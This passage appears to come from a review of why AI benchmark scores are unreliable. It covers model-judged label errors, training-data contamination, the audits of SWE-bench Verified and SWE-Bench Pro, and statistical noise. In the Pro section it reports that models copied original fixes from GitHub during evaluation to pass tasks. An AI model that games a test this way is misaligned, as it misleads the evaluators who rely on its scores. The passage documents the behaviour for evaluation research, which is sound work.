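Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that conflict with those of similar conversations. They measured the probability that Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, gave to the human choice, first without an example and then with a similar conversation and its label in the prompt. For each choice, they averaged the change over 15 such examples. If the examples greatly lowered the probability, the label might conflict with the others. A large increase was also suspicious, because it usually meant that the model had given the human choice a very low probability without an example.

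They flagged 450 pairs and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each one with the similar pair that conflicted with it most. Gemini identified 191 label errors. It judged the flagged pair to be at fault in 31.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for randomly chosen pairs, so flagging helped modestly.

Two other models, from Meta and Anthropic, then judged the same cases. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Song and colleagues explain that the models differ mainly in how strict they are about calling a label wrong. The number of errors found therefore depends heavily on the judge.

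Song and colleagues tested three models, which disagreed with about 37% of the human labels overall but with 87% to 95% of the 38 labels that all three judges rejected. The label errors had little effect on the total score. When the researchers repaired the test split using Gemini's verdicts, one model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.2%.

The tested models and the judges may agree because the human labels are wrong, or because language models share preferences that people don't have. The study can't rule out the second explanation because no people relabeled the pairs.

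### Is it circular to audit models' tests with models?

If models decide which items are wrong, a benchmark could gradually lose every item on which people and models disagree. Models would then score better without having improved. This concern applies strongly to Land and Bikel's figure of 95%. Models' answers determined the ranking, models wrote the arguments about each item, and GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models in the ranking, decided which items were mislabeled.

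When Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without GPT-5.4's answers, the ranking hardly changed and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This shows that GPT-5.4 wasn't simply confirming its own answers. However, the other models were trained on much of the same text, so they may share its mistakes.

The best reply to the objection is human review. Land and Bikel read every item with a score above 0.05, apart from those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 was often right, but sometimes supported the benchmark's answer when the item was subjective. That mistake favors the benchmark, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were correct. In *Fantastic Bugs*, human experts made the final decisions.

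The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired their benchmark without seeing Auto Benchmark Audit's findings, and the auditor didn't have access to their repairs. Auto Benchmark Audit still identified 14 of the 21 issues they fixed, or 17 with partial matches. It also flagged both coding tasks that OpenAI gave as examples of unreliable grading when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

The circularity is more serious for some faults than for others. If an instruction asks for one file and the reference solution reads another, anyone can compare the instruction with the solution and confirm the mismatch without relying on the model that flagged it. If a model rejects the answer to a chemistry question, whoever checks the objection has to know chemistry or find a source. For preference data, there may be no outside fact to check.

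Human review could also be more rigorous. Reviewers who see only flagged items, perhaps with a persuasive explanation from a model, may agree too readily. To guard against this, auditors could mix flagged and unflagged items without saying which are which, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did when they relabeled examples from SNLI and WinoGrande. Reviewing unflagged items would also show how many faults the method had missed.

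### When strong models share a mistake

A question with a correct key can produce the same pattern as the mislabeled item in the first table, where the probability of matching the key fell with ability. If the question has a tempting wrong answer, weak models may guess at random and match the key a quarter of the time, while stronger models know just enough to fall for the wrong answer and match the key less often.

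Land and Bikel looked for such cases in GPQA Diamond, where two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before the makers accepted it. Of the 165 questions they analyzed, six had a positive score, and one was in the top 200 of the whole ranking. One of the six asks which of four molecules has a particular kind of symmetry, and many models chose the same wrong molecule. Land and Bikel assumed without checking that the experts' keys are right, which would make all six false alarms.

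On easier tests, shared mistakes seem to be rare. Yue and Vance found that when 12 models unanimously contradicted an MMLU key, the key was wrong in every case they could settle. Similarly, there were 27 items in Land and Bikel's data that every model missed, not counting the reward models. When they inspected these by hand, they judged 22 to be mislabeled and five to be subjective. (The IRT method can't score such items, because it needs some models to match the key.)

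On a cleaner benchmark, a larger share of a method's warnings are false alarms. Suppose a method flags 60% of the items with wrong answer keys and 1% of the sound ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 50 wrong keys, it would flag about 30 wrong keys and ten sound items, so three-quarters of its warnings would be right. With only ten wrong keys, it would flag six of them and still about ten sound items, so most of its warnings would be false.

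On benchmarks at the limit of what models can do, an item that only a few models answer correctly may be the best evidence of a new ability, and deleting it because most strong models disagree with its answer key would remove that evidence. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high score as a reason to review an item, not to change its label. A strong model's correct answer to such an item should come with an argument or source that an expert can check, whereas an answer that matches a wrong key usually won't survive that check.

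## Contamination, and the two SWE-bench audits

A model can also match a gold label because its training data contained the item or its solution, a problem known as contamination. The risk is higher for benchmarks built from public material, because developers train models on much of the same material.

### Degrees of contamination

Training data can overlap with a benchmark in several ways:

- They can contain the exact item, word for word.
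- They can contain the solution without the question, such as a published fix for a bug.
- They can contain a paraphrase. In an example from *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), the training data ask for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the test rewords the same request.
- They can contain related background. Suppose a test includes the sentence "Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States" and the training data mention that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. *DCR* (2025) counts this as a level of contamination.

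Related background is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A model that has read about the election knows a fact, as a student would, and most tests are supposed to reward that. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a narrower criterion. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. As a practical check, they propose testing the model on other programming benchmarks, where its scores should also rise if it has really learned to program.

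They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate there, as did 76% of a set of harder problems from programming competitions. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any Python course might include, so the 100% figure partly reflects how ordinary the exercises are.

Duplicates can still raise scores a lot. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. With only four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely helped. The evidence that the model learned nothing more general is weaker, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance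 on the related comparison test, which might have missed a real improvement.

Looking up an answer during the test is a separate problem, because the answer need not be in the training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: an agent's search results may reveal which benchmark a question comes from, the agent may find the article the question was based on, or it may find a page with both the question and the answer. Cutting off the agent's internet access prevents this kind of contamination, which cleaning the training data cannot do.

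### How auditors look for contamination

A developer can check for text overlap by searching the training data for passages from a benchmark. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a scan of their training data for items from 208 benchmarks. The scan found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any one source, but the paper acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

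Even a small share of matching documents can matter, since four examples in 10,000 were enough to raise MuSR scores. Developers also miss exact copies. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers reported scores. Outsiders could find the error only because the data were public, and the developers have since fixed it.

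**Recall probes.** An auditor without the training data can test what a model remembers. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) gave models the name of a dataset and the beginning of an item, and asked for the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models part of a problem, for example the first 60%, and measured how often they completed the text exactly or gave the right answer.

A model that completes a benchmark item correctly may have guessed the rest instead of memorizing it, and a model may have learned from an item that it can't recite. Testing the model on items from outside the benchmark helps show how much is guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave the correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and up to 53% of the time for files from elsewhere. Without the comparison, all of the 76% might have looked like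 memory of the benchmark.

Other methods look for statistical traces, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to text it was trained on. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) tested three of the assumptions behind these methods on pretraining data and found that the methods could do about as badly as random guessing. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) ran five detection methods on eight benchmarks and found that they agreed too little for all of them to be right.

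**Fresh parallel tests.** If a model does worse on new items that are just as hard as the public ones, its public score is probably too high. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k to check GSM8K scores this way. People wrote its 1,205 word problems without help from language models, matching GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators trying to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems.

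Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Even the affected models could reason to some extent. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A gap doesn't show what caused it. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chose whichever version of a model scored best on it. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the training data were clean either, because a model that can solve any problem of this kind will do well on both sets. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company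 is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

One test for contamination compares a model's results on items published before and after its training ended. The model can't have trained on the later items, so better results on the older ones suggest contamination. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) says that SWE-bench's creators reported no correlation between a task's date and its difficulty. But even in August 2024 the best agents solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so this earlier check had few successes to compare. Older and newer items may also differ in difficulty for reasons other than contamination.

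For programming tasks, an auditor can also compare a model's solution with the original one. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 passing solutions with the original fixes and found that 44 had no line in common with them. A lack of shared lines doesn't rule out memorization, since a model could reproduce the idea of a memorized fix in different code. Close similarity is also weak evidence of memorization when a bug has only one obvious fix.

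### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an agent can solve problems in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is built from an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, and the pull request that resolved it. The pull request contains the change to the code, known as the gold patch, and tests for that change.

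The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The benchmark grades the agent's solution by running two groups of tests, and the solution must pass both. One group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent has solved the problem. The other group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the agent has broken anything else.

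The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent can't read. In one scikit-learn task, the agent gets an issue report that the "copy" setting has no effect. To pass the tests, its fix must show a warning about the setting in the exact words the programmers later chose.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious problem. Reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks and unclear descriptions in 38.3%, and the screening removed 68.3% of tasks overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-benchVerified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

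### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

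| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks (%) | Approximate number | Share of all 500 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5 | 49 | 9.8 |
| Wide tests | 18.8 | 26 | 5.2 |
| Other | 5.1 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 59.4 | 82 | 16.4 |

The audit therefore found faults in about 16% of the benchmark, not 59%. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faults should be more common among those. But 16% still matters for the highest scores. A model that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

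Narrow tests accept only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error.

Wide tests check behavior that the task description leaves out. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, comes from a pull request that resolved three issues in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so an agent can fix the described issue and still fail.

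### Could the models recall the fixes?

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, over up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or fixes.

Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, which would be very hard to guess. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Much of the fix follows from that hint, but the model also added the original fix's check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix had deleted. Those lines had been in the project's public code before the fix, so quoting them is better evidence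 that Claude had memorized the project's code than that it had memorized the fix.

GPT-5 could see the gold patch and could have disclosed parts of it. OpenAI used another model to check for this, but did not report what share of the tasks each model could recall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and note whether it produced details it had not yet received. Every model showed some leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes infer from knowing the project well.

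Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the issues, without changing how the software worked. Four models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. In the models they tested with each change separately, renaming caused most of the drop. On 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, that model scored 17.27% with or without the disguise, so the disguise didn't seem to make the tasks harder. This is weak evidence, because a drop proportional to the model's drop on Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

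The disguise also removes some legitimate knowledge, so the loss on Verified doesn't have to come from remembered fixes. Knowing Django, a widely used web framework, is useful in real work, but a programmer who knew it would work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it.

### When seeing the solution earns the pass

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. One Verified task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it solved the task because it had memorized that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

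A simple formula shows the effect. Let s be the probability that a model fixes the reported problem, r the probability that it remembers the unstated detail, and g the probability that it guesses or works out the detail if it doesn't remember it. Then

P(pass) = s × [r + (1 − r)g].

On a sound task, nothing is missing from the description, so g is 1 and the probability of passing is simply s. Suppose that s is 0.9 and that the tests require a detail that a model would guess only one time in ten. A model that has never seen the fix passes 9% of the time, while one that remembers the detail half of the time passes about 50% of the time. Both are equally good at fixing the problem. (Memory can also help with the fix itself, which the formula leaves out.)

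The tasks that still separated the best models on Verified were largely those o3 had failed, and more than half of those were faulty. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, so it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic instead screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and left the suspicious ones out of the main scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

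### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each task includes a problem description, written requirements and the names of new functions, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

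The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and the result was 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

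The reviewers used four categories: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit what the tests require, descriptions that mislead, and tests that check too little. OpenAI's earlier "narrow" and "wide" tests correspond to the first two.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. A model that passes 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10.3% of the benchmark, even if it solved every sound one. In general, if p is the pass rate and b is the share of broken tasks, the share that is both broken and passed is at least p + b − 1. The two reviews give somewhat different results:

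| Review | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Tasks passed at 80.3% | Fewest tasks both broken and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 587 | 56 (7.7%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 587 | 105 (14.4%) |

Some broken tasks can still be passed, and those whose tests check too little are easier to pass than they should be. The agent review counted about 30 tasks with such tests, and the engineers counted about 69. Even if the model passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It could have passed those by guessing or inferring what the tests required, remembering it from training, or looking it up.

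Models often looked up answers on this benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these tasks. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

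### What an audit of failures misses

A benchmark can make two kinds of grading error. It can reject a correct solution, which is a false failure, or accept an incorrect one, which is a false pass. As shares of all tasks,

true success rate = score + false failures − false passes.

An audit of tasks that a model failed can find only false failures, so any errors it finds will suggest that the score is too low. OpenAI's audit of Verified was of this kind. In its audit of Pro, OpenAI did look for tests that check too little, but the reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. The engineers also found such tests more than twice as often as the agents did, so this fault may be easy to overlook.

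Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for false passes on Verified. They wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests didn't reach, then generated plausible but wrong solutions and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 agents' passing solutions, and the best score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the added tests may be too strict, which would make the drop too large. False passes can also occur when the issue gives away the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check of SWE-bench in which the issue or its comments already contained the solution for about a third of the successful fixes.

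Overly strict tests affect passed tasks as well as failed ones. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, assess every task in both benchmarks. Using only the task's description and tests, each judge decided whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Aggarwal and Hu counted the tests as too strict when both judges thought some of these fixes would fail. On tasks with known answers, the pair of judges caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

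Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). The research organization Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were flawed, partly because people had already screened them. The figure for Pro is less reliable, since Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound. Their standard is also demanding. A task counts as too strict if it would reject one reasonable solution, even if nearly every programmer would choose a different one.

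To test the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions that had broken nothing else in the software, all from the top 30 entries. With the looser tests, 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more solutions through, and when they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed. Counting every newly accepted solution as correct would raise the entries' scores by 6.6 to 12 points, which they treat as an upper limit.

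One correction lowers the best score by almost 17 points, and the other could raise scores by up to 12. The corrections apply to different solutions, and both could be largely right. Nobody has applied both to the same agents and had people check the results, so it isn't clear whether scores on Verified are too high or too low overall.

For Pro, the most thorough review comes from Dan and colleagues, whose team includes the benchmark's makers at Scale AI. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents had flagged. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, but this 66% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In 247 of the 480, the fault was in the grading software or the computing environment, and another 21 were miscellaneous. The other 212, or 29% of the benchmark, had faults in the wording or the tests:

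| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |

In one task, an agent had to report the name of a Mac application from its folder. The description led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". The team repaired such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. If a change came from the engineers' review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then had to solve the task from the new description.

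Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. This suggests that most of the best models' earlier failures came from flaws in the tasks, although the repairs also gave agents more information. The new version cuts off internet access while an agent works, so the agent can't look up the fixes. The models could still have memorized them, because the projects published the fixes before developers trained these models.

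## Noise: how large a difference between scores must be

Two equally good models can get different scores even on a sound benchmark that neither has seen before. The difference can come from four sources, and adding items reduces only some of them:

| Source of variation | Example | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | The test happens to include many topics that one model knows well | Yes |
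| Randomness in answers | A model gets an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next | Yes |
| Prompt wording and format | A model does worse when the prompt ends with extra line breaks | Only the part that differs from item to item |
| Software and settings | A memory limit stops an agent before it finishes | Mostly no |

If a prompt format makes a model worse on every kind of item, a test with a million items in that format would measure the lower score very precisely. The random seed used in training also matters, but only for claims about a training method.

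### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on a random set of items and its long-run accuracy. For an accuracy of p on n independent items, it is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n].

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 80% ± 3.5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

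Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score, but the standard error formula works poorly on small tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. If an agent attempted each task once and scored 95%, the formula would give a confidence interval that extends above 100%. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova that advises against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

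### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B take the same 500-item test, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 78%, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.9 points. Someone who knows only the two scores has to combine these errors, which gives the gap a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.6 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so it looks like noise.

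A paired comparison is more precise because it uses only the 30 items on which the models differ. The other 470 show how hard the test is but not which model is better. If b items favor A and c items favor B, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(30 − 0.2) / 500 = 0.011,

or 1.1 points. The gap is now 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

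*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard test for this situation, and it gives the same result. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c) = 100/30 = 3.33, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If one of the 30 items had gone the other way, the split would have been 21 to 9 and the gap would have been significant. The 5% level should therefore not be treated as a sharp line between real and imaginary differences.

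Outsiders can't do a paired comparison from two headline scores, so Miller asks developers who compare models to publish the paired standard errors too.

### Related items and repeated answers

The formulas above assume that items are independent. MGSM, a math benchmark, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for items in the same cluster:

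SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items, i and j, in the same cluster. If a model tends to get related items right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic models on MGSM, it grew from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

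Asking a model the same question several times helps in a different way. Let x be the model's probability of getting an item right, which varies between items, and let σ² be the variance of its answers to one item. With K answers per item, the variance of the score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / n.

Repeating each question reduces only the second term, E(σ²). In Miller's example, x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. On 500 questions, the standard error would fall from 2.2 points with one answer per question to 1.6 with four, but more answers could never bring it below 1.3. Five answers to each of 100 questions therefore give a less precise score than one answer to each of 500.

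Many evaluators instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Miller advises against this. A model that was right 60% of the time on a two-choice item will now always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time will always be wrong. The answers stop varying, but the differences between items grow. In the example above, the standard error would stay at 2.2 points, and repetition could not reduce it.

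### Statistical power

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If A's true advantage over B is 2 points and the models differ on 6% of items, as in the example above, a 500-item test would find a significant difference only about 45% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 1,170 items.

Low power also distorts the differences that researchers do find. On the 500-item test, a gap usually has to be at least 2.2 points to be significant, so most significant results would overstate the true gap of 2 points. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will exaggerate progress.

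Card and colleagues estimated the power of tests in GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. The table shows the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test could detect with 80% power, alongside the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Test | Items | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Average reported improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
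| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The first three tests were too small for the improvements people were using them to measure. The estimates depend on a prediction of how often the models would agree, because most papers don't publish their models' answers to individual items.

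Some newer benchmarks are much smaller. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that two popular sets of competition math problems have 30 to 40 items each. One item can change a score by more than three points, and repeating the test with a different random seed often changed it by ten points or more.

Models with similar scores are hard to separate on large leaderboards too. Yang and Chen examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 items from six benchmarks, and found that 391 of the 394 gaps between neighboring models were not significant. Neighbors on such a long list are bound to be close, and the leaderboard may still distinguish first place from hundredth. But the total number of items makes the scores look more precise than they are. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smallest benchmarks contribute most of the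 noise. When Yang and Chen combined two of the six for one family of models, GSM8K accounted for 9% of the items and 91% of the variance.

*Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that 24 of 25 score gaps between neighboring agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard were small enough to be noise. The benchmark has 89 tasks, with at least five attempts at each. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%.

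### When the benchmark is the whole population

These calculations treat the items as a sample, but one could object that they are a fixed list, the same for every model. If a company needs a model to process exactly 500 forms and tests it on all 500, the score is the share of forms the model got right, and an interval for other forms would mislead the company.

Miller replies that a benchmark score is supposed to measure an underlying skill, so the relevant population is all the questions that could have been on the test. This is right for nearly every claim people make from benchmarks. Users of a math model, for example, will mostly bring problems that aren't in the benchmark. Even the company with 500 forms has some uncertainty, because the model might answer differently on a second run. In Miller's example, treating the 500 items as fixed reduces the standard error of a single run only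 from 2.2 to 1.8 points.

Confidence intervals based on the standard error don't account for bias in how a benchmark's makers chose its items, which they rarely draw at random. The intervals also depend on what the analyst assumes could have been on the test. When Yang and Chen allowed for MMLU covering different subjects, instead of just different questions, one of the three significant gaps on the leaderboard stopped being significant.

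### Prompt wording and format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details of prompts, such as spacing and separators, without changing their meaning. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, scores differed by as much as 76 points between the best and worst formats. The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same format for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

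Newer models are still sensitive to prompts, though the typical effects are much smaller than Sclar and colleagues' extreme case. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

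| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures somewhat overestimate the typical effect, because the table uses the lowest score and some changes will produce a low score by chance. Unlike the other changes, typos make a question harder to read, and few evaluators would add them by accident. Extra characters and paraphrases are closer to the arbitrary choices that evaluators make, and they still lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 to 5.7 points.

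A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the instability, because two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. After some changes the new ranking had a correlation of about 0.9 with the old one, but when quotation marks or line breaks were added, the correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.73.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and had models answer the multiple-choice tests with only a letter. More reasoning might help, but letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average drop in score from three kinds of word change only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both models are about a year old, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

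Sensitivity also varies between models. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found sharp differences among four models when only the requested output format changed. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (ICML 2026) reports that prompt design moved accuracy by five to nine points, up or down depending on the type of task. Evaluators can account for this by running several reasonable prompts and reporting both the average and the range.

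### Software and settings

Scores on agent benchmarks depend on the computer running the test as well as the prompt. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources. Under the strictest, a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Scores under the most and least generous allocations differed by six points, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before, so the most generous allocation was in effect an easier test. The makers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose new limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

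Access to tools can change a score even more. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% on a materials science benchmark with tools and 38% without them.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides an evaluator's choices into how they run the benchmark and how they access the model. Standard testing programs use different prompts and temperatures even for the same benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the largest swings in scores came from the choice of API provider, the company that hosts the model.

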